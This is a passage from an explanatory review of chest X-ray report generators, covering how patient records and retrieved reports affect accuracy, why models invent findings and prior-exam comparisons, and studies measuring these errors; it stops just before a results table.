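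Nicolson and colleagues also compare their final system with ten others and attribute its lead to the patient data. This comparison is weaker evidence than the table because the system had the highest RadGraph F1 on the findings section only after a last stage of training that rewarded similarity to the radiologist's report. Before that stage it scored 0.251, below several systems that don't use emergency records, and afterwards it scored 0.304.

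### ICGF-CXRMate: a record in 16 vectors

If long inputs are the problem, a shorter version of the record might work better. *ICGF-CXRMate* (Tran, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) uses the same data and four sources as CXRMate-ED, but compresses the record before the decoder receives it.

The compressor has 16 queries, which are lists of numbers learned in training, much like METransformer's expert tokens. The queries first gather information from the image through attention, then use it to select information from the record. This is meant to draw out different entries for an X-ray showing a large heart than for one showing a broken rib. The output is always 16 vectors, however long the record is. In CXRMate-ED, by comparison, the record takes up about 102 positions in the average input.

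The 16 vectors reach the decoder in two ways. It receives them directly, and the program also mixes them into the image features:

new image features = E + tanh(α) × (G ⊙ C)

E is the original image features, and C is the information drawn from the 16 vectors for each image patch. G is a gate with values between 0 and 1, and α is a learned number that starts at 0. Since tanh(0) = 0, the record has no effect on the image features at first, and training then adjusts how much effect it has.

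Before the final reward-based training, this design had a RadGraph F1 of 0.289, compared with 0.240 for Tran and colleagues' own run of CXRMate-ED. After that training, its RadGraph F1 was 0.339 against 0.301, but its clinical F1 was slightly lower, at 0.323 against 0.326. The baseline may be a little weak, as the original CXRMate-ED paper reports 0.255 for the design that scored 0.240 in the new run.

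The ablations cast doubt on the explanation for the gain.

| Version | Clinical F1 | RadGraph F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain compression to 16 vectors | 0.290 | 0.284 |
| + queries that consult the image | 0.264 | 0.246 |
| + gated mixing into the image features | 0.308 | 0.284 |
| + both | 0.309 | 0.289 |

Plain compression produces almost all of the improvement in RadGraph F1. Conditioning the queries on the image first, the paper's main idea, made the reports much worse on its own and only slightly better when combined with the gate. RadGraph F1 also varied unevenly with the number of queries, from 0.256 with 8 to 0.289 with 16, 0.278 with 32 and 0.285 with 48. Some of these differences may be chance variation between training runs. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the system only on data from one hospital.

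Compression makes it harder for the reader to trace a report back to the patient's record. A hospital can still show the original record beside the report, but the decoder receives 16 vectors, each a blend of the record and the image, and none corresponds to a particular medicine or symptom. If the compressor loses the word "pacemaker", nobody can see the loss by inspecting the vectors. CXRMate-ED gives the decoder a separate embedding for each piece of text, although it too turns numbers and categories into blends. With either system, someone could test the influence of one entry at a time by deleting it from the record, running the program again and seeing whether the report changes, but this wouldn't give the reader a source for each sentence.

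### SEI and PriorRG: the reason for the exam and the previous image

*Structural Entities Extraction and Patient Indications Incorporation for Chest X-ray Report Generation* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) combines both kinds of document in a system called SEI. SEI retrieves the report of a patient with a similar image, then uses attention to pick out the parts relevant to the new patient's image and indication. Its memory-driven decoder comes from R2Gen.

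SEI therefore allows a direct comparison between a similar case's report, taken from another patient, and the patient's own indication. The similar case alone gave a clinical F1 of 0.474 and a RadGraph F1 of 0.241, while the indication alone gave 0.457 and 0.252, so neither was clearly better. Using both gave 0.460 and 0.249. Liu and colleagues suggest that the two sources interfere with each other and that missing indications make the combination unstable.

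*PriorRG* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a later system by several of the same researchers, drops the similar case and adds the patient's previous X-ray. It uses attention to compare each part of the current image with the earlier one. A set of 128 learned vectors condenses the indication and history, and the result guides what the system takes from the images. The system learns to match the images and this context to the right reports before it learns to write. If the earlier image or the indication and history are missing, it works with what remains.

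PriorRG has a micro-F1 of 0.511 on MIMIC-CXR, compared with 0.460 for SEI. It found 32% of pneumothorax cases and 21% of pneumonia cases, compared with 4% and 7% for SEI. SEI also receives the indication, so most of the gain must come from something else. The earlier image isn't the main reason either, because it raised F1 only from 0.507 to 0.511, even though 88% of the test images had one. But clinical F1 can't fully measure the value of the earlier image, because the 14 labels record whether an effusion is present, not whether it has grown.

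### C-SRRG: the record as part of a prompt

Both of those systems use small decoders. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context*, tested three larger medical vision-language models, which can take the record as ordinary text. Their framework, C-SRRG, puts labelled sections for the indication, technique and comparison into the prompt, along with all current views and up to two earlier exams with their reports. The models write structured reports that list findings under headings for each part of the body. GPT-4 helped convert the original reports into this format, so the reference reports may contain its mistakes.

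The added context improved all three models. These are F1 scores for the findings in structured reports:

| Model | Findings, one image only | Findings, with context | Impression, one image only | Impression, with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXagent, 3 billion parameters | 0.417 | 0.431 | 0.543 | 0.551 |
| MedGemma, 4 billion | 0.402 | 0.434 | 0.527 | 0.571 |
| Lingshu, 7 billion | 0.387 | 0.436 | 0.493 | 0.570 |

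Kang and colleagues conclude that context matters more as models get larger. Three models from different developers are weak evidence for this, and the largest also had the most room to improve because it did worst without context. CheXagent's impressions used only the indication, since training failed with the full context.

Giving a model a record it hasn't learned to use brings little benefit. On the impression, MedGemma scored 0.527 with no context, 0.526 with context only in testing, and 0.516 with context only in training. It improved to 0.571 only when both training and testing included context. Training with context also reduced invented comparisons, even when the model received no context in testing.

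Kang and colleagues also added the context to MedGemma's input one part at a time:

| Input | Findings | Impression |
|---|---|---|
| One image | 0.406 | 0.516 |
| + other views | 0.419 | 0.534 |
| + indication | 0.420 | 0.550 |
| + technique | 0.432 | 0.559 |
| + comparison section and earlier exams | 0.434 | 0.571 |

The indication had almost no effect on the findings but improved the impression. This makes sense because the findings describe the image, while the impression answers the doctor's question. Surprisingly, the technique section improved the findings more than the indication and the earlier exams combined, even though it contains text such as "Chest single view", which names no disease.

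### Harrison.Rad 1.5

The research systems were trained on public data, mostly from one hospital. Harrison.Rad 1.5, a commercial model, was trained on about 6.5 million exams and covers mammograms and X-rays of the whole body. Its training included conversations about real cases, some of which involved comparing an image with an earlier one. A version called HR1.5+ can also use the company's other models.

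The exam for British radiologists isn't public, so Harrison.ai built a simulation of it with 16 papers of 25 abnormal X-rays each and used a language model to grade the answers. According to the *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*, HR1.5+ passed 10 of the 16 papers and HR1.5 passed 8. The general-purpose models GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 passed none.

On ReXGradient, a public chest X-ray benchmark, the models received the patient's demographics and the indication along with the images. A language model acting as judge scored HR1.5+ at 73.0%, compared with 66.6% for the best competitor, CheXOne. But CheXOne had a much higher RadGraph F1, at 0.232 against 0.142. Harrison.ai considers the judge more reliable because RadGraph F1 depends heavily on wording. That criticism is reasonable, but it means the company's lead depends on another language model's scoring. In a test of the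 previous version, Harrison.Rad 1, run by Mass General Brigham and the American College of Radiology, doctors found 65.4% of its drafts clinically acceptable, compared with 79.6% of radiologists' reports. Neither version has clearance for clinical use.

These scores don't show how much the record contributed. The company's worked examples are more informative, although it chose them. In one, HR1.5+ received two X-rays of a patient on the second day of antibiotics and correctly reported that the pneumonia and the effusion had worsened. The company acknowledges that subtler changes are harder to detect in a single pass, so its production system reads each exam separately and then compares the results.

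### Does the record give away the answer?

A program given the patient's record could score higher without getting any better at reading images, most simply by copying from the record. In one of Tran and colleagues' examples, a patient had pain at the site of a dialysis catheter, and ICGF-CXRMate correctly reported a catheter on the right that ended in the heart's right atrium. The program could have gotten the catheter's presence from the record, and the position it reported is common for dialysis catheters, so the correct sentence doesn't prove that the program located the catheter in the image.

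The record may also reveal how the radiologist is likely to phrase the report. The ablations of SEI and PriorRG suggest that this effect is large.

| System | What was added | BLEU | Clinical F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEI | Indication | 0.109 → 0.128 | 0.474 → 0.460 |
| PriorRG, basic version | Indication and history | 0.108 → 0.170 | 0.472 → 0.487 |
| PriorRG, with more detailed image features | Indication and history | 0.102 → 0.173 | 0.496 → 0.507 |
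| PriorRG, basic version | More detailed image features | 0.108 → 0.102 | 0.472 → 0.496 |

The text from the record raised PriorRG's BLEU by more than half but its clinical F1 by only 0.011 to 0.015. More detailed image features raised F1 by more than the text did but slightly lowered BLEU. In a matching test, the clinical text also helped PriorRG identify the particular report far more than the disease. Given an image and 1,000 reports, PriorRG ranked a report from the correct exam first 28% of the time without the text and 40% of the time with it, while the share of top-ranked reports with the right disease rose only from 60% to 64%.

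One possible explanation is that the choice of heading reveals which template or which group of radiologists produced the report. In Nicolson and colleagues' data, 66% of reports have an indication section and 34% have a history section, but only one exam has both. C-SRRG's gain from the technique section could have a similar cause, or the technique may be a clue to how ill the patient is, since portable X-rays are often used for patients who can't leave their beds.

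Clinical F1 is mostly unaffected by wording, but it doesn't distinguish between findings read from the image and diagnoses inferred from the record. Suppose the signs in an image are twice as likely in patients with edema as in patients without it. If 8% of all patients have edema, a patient with these signs has about a 15% chance of having it. If the record shows heart failure and a diuretic, and 40% of such patients have edema, the same signs imply a 57% chance. A program that reports edema only in the second case has read the image equally well in both.

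In one real example from its report, Harrison.ai gave four models an X-ray of a patient whose cancer had spread to both lungs. From the image alone, HR1.5+ identified the cancer, while GPT-5.4, Gemini and Claude all suggested pneumonia. When the prompt added that the patient was receiving chemotherapy for a tumor that had started in pregnancy tissue, Gemini and Claude changed their answer to cancer. Even with the history, Claude still reported no central line, although one was visible in the image.

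Two further tests would separate the effects more clearly. One is to give the program the record without the image and see how much of the score remains. The other is to pair an image with another patient's record and count how many findings change. A program that reads the image should still report a visible pneumothorax whichever record it receives.

A program can reasonably make inferences from the record, because radiologists do too, and a report that names the likely diagnosis is more useful than one that only describes what the image shows. The danger is that the doctor may count the same evidence twice. A doctor who prescribed a diuretic for suspected edema will take a report of edema as confirmation from the X-ray, but the report doesn't confirm the diagnosis if the program relied mainly on the prescription. A hospital could reduce this risk by generating one draft from the image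 alone and another with the record, and showing the radiologist where they differ.

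## Findings invented from patterns in the training data

Without a document, a generator has only the image and what its weights retain from training. It can fluently and confidently report an effusion that the patient doesn't have. The training reports make some false findings much more likely than others.

### Why a common finding can beat the one in the image

The average word-by-word training penalty is lowest when the decoder's probabilities match how often each word follows the same text and image features in the training data. If the encoder represents two diseases with almost the same numbers, the decoder can only choose between them by how common each disease is.

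Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 200 of 1,000 training patients have atelectasis, 20 have a lung nodule, and nobody has both. A weak encoder detects only a faint shadow in half of the patients with atelectasis and 80% of those with a nodule. A better encoder can recognize a sharp, round shadow, which is rare in atelectasis.

| | Atelectasis | Nodule |
|---|---|---|
| Training patients | 200 | 20 |
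| Patients with a faint shadow | 100 | 16 |
| Probability given a faint shadow | 86% | 14% |
| Patients with a sharp, round shadow | 4 | 16 |
| Probability given a sharp, round shadow | 20% | 80% |

With the weak encoder, a decoder that gave each finding a probability of 50% would have an average penalty of 0.69. Probabilities of 86% and 14% lower it to 0.40, so training pushes the decoder towards them.

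For a patient with a nodule, a program that always picks the most likely word writes "atelectasis", adding an unsupported finding and omitting the nodule. It would do the same for all 16 patients with a nodule and a faint shadow, so nodules would never appear in the reports even though they account for 14% of these cases. To overcome the difference in frequency, the encoder needs a feature that is more than ten times as common in patients with a nodule as in patients with atelectasis. If the most likely wording is instead a stock phrase such as "the lungs are clear", the program omits the nodule without inventing a finding.

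One wrong word can also lead to more errors. During training, the decoder always continues a radiologist's sentence, but in use it continues its own, so it isn't trained to recover from its own mistakes. *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors* (Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar) cites earlier work that attributes false findings to this mismatch.

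### A fixed report that outscored three models

There has been evidence for several years that generators could score well with little information from the image. *Encoder-decoder models for chest X-ray report generation* (Babar, van Laarhoven and Marchiori, 2021) compared three image-to-text models with a program that gave every patient the same report. The models were Show, Attend and Tell (SA&T), a general captioning method; MRA, which writes a report sentence by sentence; and CDGPT2, which feeds image features and predicted disease tags to the language model GPT-2. The fixed report was the training report that best matched the others on a chosen score.

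The fixed report reached a diagnostic accuracy of 0.91 on the findings sections of IU X-Ray, compared with 0.877 for SA&T. The table gives the results for findings and impressions together. Babar and colleagues obtained the shuffled scores by randomly reassigning each model's reports to other patients.

| | Accuracy | Accuracy, shuffled | BLEU | BLEU, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA&T | 0.870 | 0.862 | 0.105 | 0.088 |
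| MRA | 0.874 | 0.875 | 0.094 | 0.092 |
| CDGPT2 | 0.863 | 0.854 | 0.107 | 0.092 |
| One fixed report | 0.910 | – | 0.130 | – |

Swapping reports between patients barely changed the models' scores, which suggests that the models did not rely heavily on the images. Even an ungrammatical string of frequent words scored higher on BLEU (0.115) than any of the three models.

The fixed report's accuracy is high largely because about 70% of the IU X-Ray reports are normal and accuracy counts every disease that is correctly absent. For a patient with a single abnormality, a normal report gets 12 of the 14 labels right, an accuracy of 0.86, although it misses the abnormality. Clinical F1 is much harder to inflate in this way, because a report that never mentions a disease has a recall of zero for it.

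Small gains in BLEU on IU X-Ray are therefore weak evidence of medical knowledge. Having the right image raised SA&T's BLEU by only 0.017. The knowledge graphs described earlier added 0.003 or 0.004 on this dataset, and R2Gen's memory raised BLEU from 0.135 to 0.165. Chen and colleagues report no clinical scores for IU X-Ray, so the memory's gain could come entirely from better phrasing. However, Babar and colleagues did not test R2Gen or any other memory network, and they lacked the computing power to train their three models on MIMIC-CXR.

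### Do newer models use the image?

Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled version of the shuffling test in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*. They asked eight systems 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, such as whether a certain finding is present. They then repeated the questions about findings with another patient's X-ray. If the new X-ray has the opposite label, a system that reads images perfectly should change every answer it got right.

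LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model, answered yes to every question. Mistral-Small-4 changed about as many answers when the label stayed the same as when the label changed. Four systems used the image, but they changed only 48% to 60% of their correct answers when the label was reversed. On a balanced set of 200 cases, the systems scored between 50% and 73%, while two radiologists scored 86% and 82%.

Part of the problem is that the image signal is weak, as in the nodule example. One of the four systems that used the image is a simple classifier that has no language model and works from image features alone. It still kept about 40% of its answers when the label was reversed, so language habits don't explain the whole problem.

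Yes-or-no questions can hide this problem when the right answer is always yes. A language model that received no image got 91.8% right on a subset where every finding was present, because it nearly always answered yes. These percentages don't apply to report generators, since writing a report is a different task, in which nobody names the finding in advance.

*MEDHEVAL* (Chang, Kass-Hout and colleagues, 2025) tested seven general methods for reducing false statements, with mixed results. One method, PAI, strengthens the decoder's attention to the image, which should reduce inventions if a weak image signal causes them. PAI raised the accuracy of LLaVA-Med on closed questions about chest X-rays from 0.698 to 0.726, but when the same model wrote free text, its score for invented content worsened from 20.9 to 27.3 (lower is better). The methods were less effective when a model had read the image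 correctly but applied wrong medical knowledge, for example by naming asthma as a cause of consolidation. They largely failed when the model overlooked the patient's history, and some made those errors worse.

### Comparisons with exams the model never received

Invented comparisons with earlier exams are the clearest case of invention learned from training data, because their source is easy to find there. Ramesh and colleagues searched MIMIC-CXR for 18 keywords such as "unchanged", "prior" and "stable", and found at least one in 76.3% of the reports. This is an overestimate, since the most common keyword, "change", also occurs in phrases such as "degenerative changes". Using a different keyword list, Nguyen, Chen and colleagues found references to earlier exams in 52.6% of training reports (*Pragmatic Radiology Report Generation*, 2023).

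A decoder that receives one image usually has no information about whether an earlier exam exists, so it uses the most frequent wording in its training data, which includes a comparison. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Suppressing Prior-Comparison Hallucinations in Radiology Report Generation via Semantically Decoupled Latent Steering* that a false "stable" can delay treatment and a false "worsening" can lead to an unnecessary procedure.

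Ramesh and colleagues tried to remove the pattern at its source:

1. They edited 103 reports by hand to remove every reference to an earlier exam.
2. They used most of these to train GILBERT, a network that marks each word in a report as "keep" or "remove".
3. They ran GILBERT on 226,759 MIMIC-CXR reports to produce a cleaned dataset, now known as CXR-PRO.

The number of keywords fell by 68%, from 259,376 to 82,074. GILBERT can delete words but not replace them, so "The cardiomediastinal and hilar contours are unchanged" became a fragment with no verb. The original sentence is also hard to repair, because "unchanged" can describe either normal or abnormal contours. The radiologist and two medical students who prepared the test reports had to replace such phrases with a description of the current state.

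Ramesh and colleagues then retrained CXR-RePaiR on the cleaned reports to produce CXR-ReDonE. When it retrieved whole reports, cleaning raised RadGraph F1 from 0.090 to 0.093. The test reports contained no comparisons either, so omitting comparisons would raise the score by itself. Nguyen and colleagues later found statements that a program couldn't infer from its input, including comparisons, recommendations and mentions of phone calls to doctors, in 75.6% of CXR-RePaiR's reports and 51.8% of CXR-ReDonE's. Both systems copy stored text, so these results don't show how cleaning affects a model that composes its own sentences.

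In *Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation*, 43.0% of a model's reports referred to earlier exams that the model had never received. Removing every training sentence with such a reference cut these errors by 99.8% but also lowered clinical F1 by 4.0%. F1 probably fell because a sentence like "the effusion has increased" also states that there is an effusion, and deleting it removes both facts.

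Nguyen and colleagues instead had a language model rewrite the reports, so that "new large right pneumothorax" became "large right pneumothorax". They fine-tuned the language model LLaMA to write reports from predicted diseases and the indication. When it was trained on the rewritten reports, the share of its outputs containing statements it couldn't infer from these inputs fell from 32.2% to 18.5%, and F1 on five common findings rose from 0.404 to 0.427. Rewriting therefore seems better than deleting, although keyword counts probably miss some invented statements.

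Li and colleagues raise the same objection as Sloan, Simpson and Mirmehdi, that cleaning also prevents valid comparisons. One alternative is to supply the earlier exams during training, which reduced invented comparisons in the work of Kang and colleagues. Li and colleagues propose another that needs no retraining. They take pairs of reports on the same image, with and without comparisons, and record how the decoder's internal numbers differ. From these differences they compute a direction v that stands for comparison language. While the program writes, it shifts each internal state h along this direction:

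new h = h + λv, where λ is negative

The program then rescales the result to its original length. A hospital could switch the correction off whenever an earlier exam is available. On MIMIC-CXR, the correction lowered a classifier's average probability of a reference to an earlier exam from 0.237 to 0.189, or by only a fifth. Clinical F1 rose from 0.224 to 0.321. This supports the idea that comparison language is partly a learned pattern separate from the image, since weakening it didn't make the findings less accurate. The method was harder to apply to LLaVA-Med, which connects images and text differently.

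Models can learn other routine sentences in the same way. *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2025) tested five models on emergency patients, and one of them, MedVersa, invented a statement about communication with a physician. A doctor who reads that a colleague already knows about an urgent finding might not call that colleague.

### HalluCXR: which findings do models invent?

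*HalluCXR*, from May 2026, breaks its results down by finding. It tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen2-VL, InternVL2, LLaVA-NeXT and BiomedCLIP on 856 chest X-rays from 220 patients. BiomedCLIP picks findings from a list, while the others write text. For each X-ray, each model had to describe all the findings, answer a yes-or-no question and suggest possible diagnoses, for a total of 15,408 answers. Depending on the model, 62% to 82% of answers contained at least one invention or omission.

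The errors on individual findings fit the frequency explanation. Models most often invented lung opacity (29.6%), pleural effusion (28.2%) and an enlarged heart (24.1%), which are also the most common findings in the test set. They most often missed an enlarged mediastinum (79.8%), fractures (75.0%) and pneumothorax (71.2%). But the study couldn't examine the commercial models' training data, and a fracture is also harder to see than a large effusion. The rates for rare findings are based on few images. For example, only 18 images showed fractures.

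The models made some of their worst errors on normal X-rays. Gemini 3 Flash made an error in 89% of its answers about them, GPT-5.1 in 54% and BiomedCLIP in 8%. Across the models, 51.9% of the errors on normal images were severe, compared with 27% to 44% on abnormal ones. However, only Gemini made severe errors in a larger share of its answers on normal images than on every group of abnormal ones. Asking for possible diagnoses also invites speculation when there is nothing to diagnose.

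*HalluCXR* suggests that the models learned from too many abnormal reports, but doesn't test this. In MIMIC-CXR, 41% of the training reports have no abnormal finding, by Nguyen and colleagues' count. Generators can also make the opposite error. *Generating Reports or Repeating Templates?* (2026) describes "template collapse" in chest CT reporting, where a model's reports drift towards a generic normal report whatever the scan shows. Whether a model repeats a common disease or a common normal sentence depends on the training data and probably also on the instructions. *HalluCXR*'s prompt asked for specific locations and severities, which may have encouraged the models to find something.

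Longer answers were more likely to contain errors. Answers with errors averaged 1,297 characters, while those without averaged 402. A randomly chosen answer with an error was longer than a randomly chosen one without about 78% of the time. Much of this difference comes from the type of question, since yes-or-no answers are short and have less room for mistakes. Among the open-ended descriptions, which are closest to real reports, the figure drops to about 65%. Length could help a hospital choose which drafts to check first, but short drafts can also contain errors.

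The study also combined the six models by letting them vote on each finding. Its headline figure, an 84.8% reduction in inventions, comes from a rule that gives more weight to models with a good record on the finding in question. The starting point for this percentage is a rule that accepts any finding mentioned by at least one of the six models, which no single model would match. The published precision and recall translate into the following numbers for every 100 findings that are really present:

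| Rule for accepting a finding | Correctly reported | Missed | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one model reports it | 88 | 12 | 211 |
| At least three models report it | 47 | 53 | 35 |
| Votes weighted by how reliable each model's stated confidence is | 64 | 36 | 64 |
| Votes weighted by each model's record on that finding | 48 | 52 | 32 |
| At least four models report it | 27 | 73 | 5 |

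The rule with the 84.8% reduction misses more than half of the real findings. As with METransformer's vote, requiring agreement removes isolated inventions, but also real findings that only one or two models detected. The best rule depends on how the output will be used. The omissions may be tolerable if a radiologist will read every image anyway, but they would be unacceptable in a system that decides which patients need no further attention.

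### Do memory modules or expert tokens make this worse?

Most of this evidence is about models in general. Babar and colleagues, Lotfinia and colleagues and *HalluCXR* didn't test a memory network, a trainable knowledge base or expert tokens. Their results show what can go wrong when a model stores knowledge in its weights, and document-grounded systems also have weights.

A memory module could plausibly raise or lower the error rate. It is trained with the same word-by-word penalty as the rest of the network, so it may reinforce the most frequent phrases. But it might also preserve a rare pattern, such as a nodule, that the decoder would otherwise lose.

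None of the studies of memory networks or expert tokens discussed so far compares the number of unsupported findings with and without the module, with everything else kept the same. R2Gen's ablation comes closest. Recall rose and precision stayed flat when the memory was added, but the ablation didn't count unsupported findings directly. Ramesh and colleagues show a report in which R2Gen calls the heart's outline "stable" although it was given only the current exam. A memory clearly doesn't prevent this error, but one example can't show whether it makes the error more common.

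*Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation* measures hallucination in its ablation. Adding a component that combines a memory summary with retrieved reports raised the hallucination rate from 41.5% to 46.0% and recall from 0.490 to 0.547. Since the summary and the retrieved reports were added together, either could be responsible. The training method affected the hallucination rate more than this component. The complete system's rate was 48.1% with a fixed balance between learning to write and learning to diagnose, and 39.1% with a learned balance.

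Researchers can also mistake invented findings for learned knowledge. Tao and colleagues show a generated report that is longer and more detailed than the radiologist's, and take the extra detail as a sign that their memory bank has learned the features of specific diseases. They may be right, since radiologists don't mention everything they see, but the extra details could also be invented. The only way to find out is to check them against the image.

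A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could train the same network with and without the memory, or with one expert token and with seven, then give each version a few hundred normal X-rays and have radiologists count the diseases it reports. They would need to compare reports of similar length, because R2Gen's memory makes its reports longer.

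## Errors that documents bring into the report

A document could prevent some of these invented findings. If a decoder can barely tell a nodule from atelectasis in the image, a similar patient's report or a line in the patient's own record can help it choose correctly. But a document can also lead the decoder to report a finding that the patient doesn't have. The effect on accuracy depends on how often documents fit the patient and on what the generator does when they don't.

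### More accurate reports with more false findings

Idoko and colleagues measured both effects in September 2026. They took 100 exams from MIMIC-CXR and had the general-purpose model LLaVA-1.5 write three reports on each. For the first report, it received only the image. For the second, it also received the reports of the three most similar exams of other patients, which BiomedCLIP picked from a pool of 400. For the third, it received reports that the researchers had chosen to conflict with the patient's diseases.

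The CheXbert labeler marked the findings in every report. A false finding counted as retrieval-induced if it appeared in the generated report and in at least one of the three supplied reports, but not in the radiologist's report on that exam.

| | Image only | Similar patients' reports | Mismatched reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical F1 | 0.201 | 0.402 | 0.043 |
| Reports with any unsupported finding | 32% | 80% | 98% |
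| Reports with a retrieval-induced false finding | 0% | 76% | 98% |

Ordinary retrieval doubled clinical F1 but also more than doubled the share of reports with an unsupported finding. As with R2Gen's memory, a program can raise its F1 by reporting more findings, even if many of the extra ones are wrong. Suppose a group of patients has 10 findings in all. A program that reports one of them and invents another has an F1 of 0.17. If it instead reports five of them and invents eight others, its F1 rises to 0.43. If a paper gave only clinical F1, the middle column would look like a clear success.

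Some of the false findings could match the supplied reports by coincidence, since three full reports mention many diseases. To estimate how often this happens, Idoko and colleagues compared the image-only reports with the documents that LLaVA would have received for the same exams. In 18% of exams, a false finding in the image-only report also appeared in those unseen documents. This is far below 76% and 98%, but it probably underestimates coincidental matches. Only 32% of the image-only reports contained any false finding, and a report with more false findings has more chances to match by coincidence.

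### Another patient's details

The copied wording is stronger evidence because it is much less likely to occur by chance. When LLaVA was given similar patients' reports, 95% of the reports it wrote contained a run of at least eight words that appeared in the supplied documents but not in the radiologist's report. None of the image-only reports did. The longest copied run in a report was typically 17 words, and in one case 70.

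Many of these runs of copied text described a particular patient. LLaVA copied "a large thyroid goiter as seen on prior CT", "right breast is absent" and the exact position of a central line into reports on other patients. The 14 CheXpert labels don't include a goiter or a missing breast, so the 76% figure doesn't count these errors. They may also be harder for a doctor to catch than a wrong diagnosis, because a specific detail about an earlier scan reads as if someone had looked it up.

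For one exam, the radiologist's report listed no disease, and LLaVA listed none when given only the image. When given similar patients' reports, LLaVA added a lung lesion that appeared only in those reports. When given mismatched reports, it added six false findings.

In 55 of the 100 exams, retrieved reports also helped LLaVA correctly report a finding that it had missed from the image alone. But it copied helpful and harmful findings in the same way. At least one finding from the supplied documents appeared in 91% of its reports after ordinary retrieval and in all of them after mismatched retrieval.

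### Why normal X-rays retrieved abnormal reports

Of the 100 patients' exams, 28 had no disease label, and for 24 of these, at least one of the three retrieved reports described an abnormality. Idoko and colleagues attribute this to the search, which compares images mainly by anatomy and by how the X-ray was taken, so a healthy patient's image can closely match that of a sick patient with the same build.

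The mix of reports in the pool may explain much of this result too. If 28% of the pool was normal, as in the test exams, three reports drawn at random would include at least one abnormal report 98% of the time. BiomedCLIP's 86% is a little better. Retrieving a single report would help, but even the most similar report was abnormal for 15 of the 28 normal exams. A hospital could also add more normal reports to the pool, and Idoko and colleagues argue that the balance of normal and abnormal reports in a collection directly affects patients.

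Using a retrieved report only if its image is very similar to the patient's would not have prevented false findings in this experiment. Idoko and colleagues split the exams into four groups by the similarity of the best match, and the rates of retrieval-induced false findings were 80%, 80%, 60% and 84%, from least to most similar. Nearly all the similarity scores fell between 0.86 and 0.98, a narrow range for separating good matches from bad ones.

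### How far the result extends

The experiment's 100 exams came from only 27 patients, so many of the results aren't independent. The pool held reports on only 99 patients, and a larger pool would probably contain better matches. Idoko and colleagues point out that small hospitals with few stored reports, where automated reporting might be most useful, would face the same problem.

The choice of generator matters more. LLaVA-1.5 wasn't built to write radiology reports, and it left out many findings under all three conditions. It also had no training in judging which parts of a retrieved report apply to the patient, whereas the LLaVA model that Sun and colleagues fine-tuned probably learned to discount poor matches. The 76% figure therefore applies to pasting reports into the prompt of a model without such training, and a purpose-built system should do better.

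In *Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation*, two physicians still found an incorrect or unsupported statement in 20 of 22 reports from a radiology-specific system, compared with all 22 from its baseline. Part of the problem is that whole retrieved reports contain irrelevant material. *AR-RRG* also warns about this, and RA-RRG's short phrases are meant to avoid it.

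### Filtering by disease label

If similar images are a poor guide, a system could instead keep only the reports whose diseases match the patient's. Idoko and colleagues measured the match as

overlap = labels in both reports / labels in either report

Suppose the patient has an effusion and edema, and a retrieved report mentions an effusion, atelectasis and a fracture. The two share one label out of four, so the overlap is 0.25. A filter with a threshold of 0.2 would keep this report, even though it contains two findings the patient doesn't have. A threshold of 0.4 would discard it, along with its correct description of the effusion.

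The table shows what each filter would leave for the generator to read, on average per exam.

| Filter | Reports kept | Unsupported findings in them | Share of the patient's findings covered | Normal exams with no abnormal report left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.00 | 2.18 | 0.60 | 4 of 28 |
| Most similar image only | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.33 | 13 of 28 |
| Label overlap of at least 0.2 | 1.42 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 28 of 28 |
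| Label overlap of at least 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 28 of 28 |
| No label that the patient lacks | 1.28 | 0 | 0.27 | 28 of 28 |

The threshold of 0.2 removes 61% of the unsupported findings and loses none of the useful coverage. This is encouraging because it means the harmful and helpful reports were largely separate. A filter of this kind could not have separated them if every useful report had also mentioned many irrelevant diseases.

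But the filter used the labels from the radiologist's own report, which a working system wouldn't have. A filter that uses the right answers is bound to remove wrong ones, so the unchanged coverage is more informative than the 61%. When Idoko and colleagues replaced the true labels with those from LLaVA's image-only report, coverage fell to 0.16 because that report missed so much. They calculated only what the generator would receive, and didn't generate new reports from the filtered documents.

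*LaB-RAG* applies the same idea with predicted labels. Small classifiers predict the labels from the image, and the system keeps only stored reports whose labels match the prediction exactly. From these, it selects the five reports with the most similar images and passes them, along with the predicted labels, to Mistral-7B, which writes the report without the image as input. For the findings section on MIMIC-CXR, this raised clinical F1 by about 11% over plain retrieval. Using the true labels instead improved the results further, so a better classifier should make the filter more useful. The experiments didn't count unsupported findings separately, so they don't show how many copied errors the filter prevented. *MARCH* (2026) describes a similar search for CT scans that uses predictions for 18 abnormalities.

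A report can have the right labels and still get the details wrong. In an example from *LaB-RAG*, the radiologist described a thin catheter that entered through the right arm, with its tip in the upper part of the large vein above the heart. The generated report described a catheter in the right side of the neck, with its tip in the lower part of that vein. Both catheters count as "support devices", and the generated report had a perfect clinical F1 but a RadGraph F1 of 0.48.

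Like RA-RRG's search, the filter depends on what a network learned in training. If the classifier misses a pneumothorax, the filter will discard the reports that mention one.

### Misleading text about the right patient

Using the patient's own record avoids the problem of choosing another, similar patient, but the record can be out of date or wrong. A prior report may describe pneumonia that has since cleared, and a colleague's preliminary note may contain a mistake.

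*MC-CXR* (Lee, Kim and Choi, August 2026) tests how models handle such errors. It uses 240 chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, each with one main finding that a radiologist confirmed. For each case, the radiologist chose a plausible wrong finding and rewrote the indication, the prior report and a preliminary note to suggest it, keeping details such as the side and severity. For comparison, the models also received non-misleading versions of the texts and misleading images, such as another patient's X-ray presented as the earlier exam.

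Ten models had to pick one finding from a list of 12. Lee and colleagues first noted which cases a model got right from the image alone, then added the extra material and counted how many of those answers became wrong. These are averages over the ten models:

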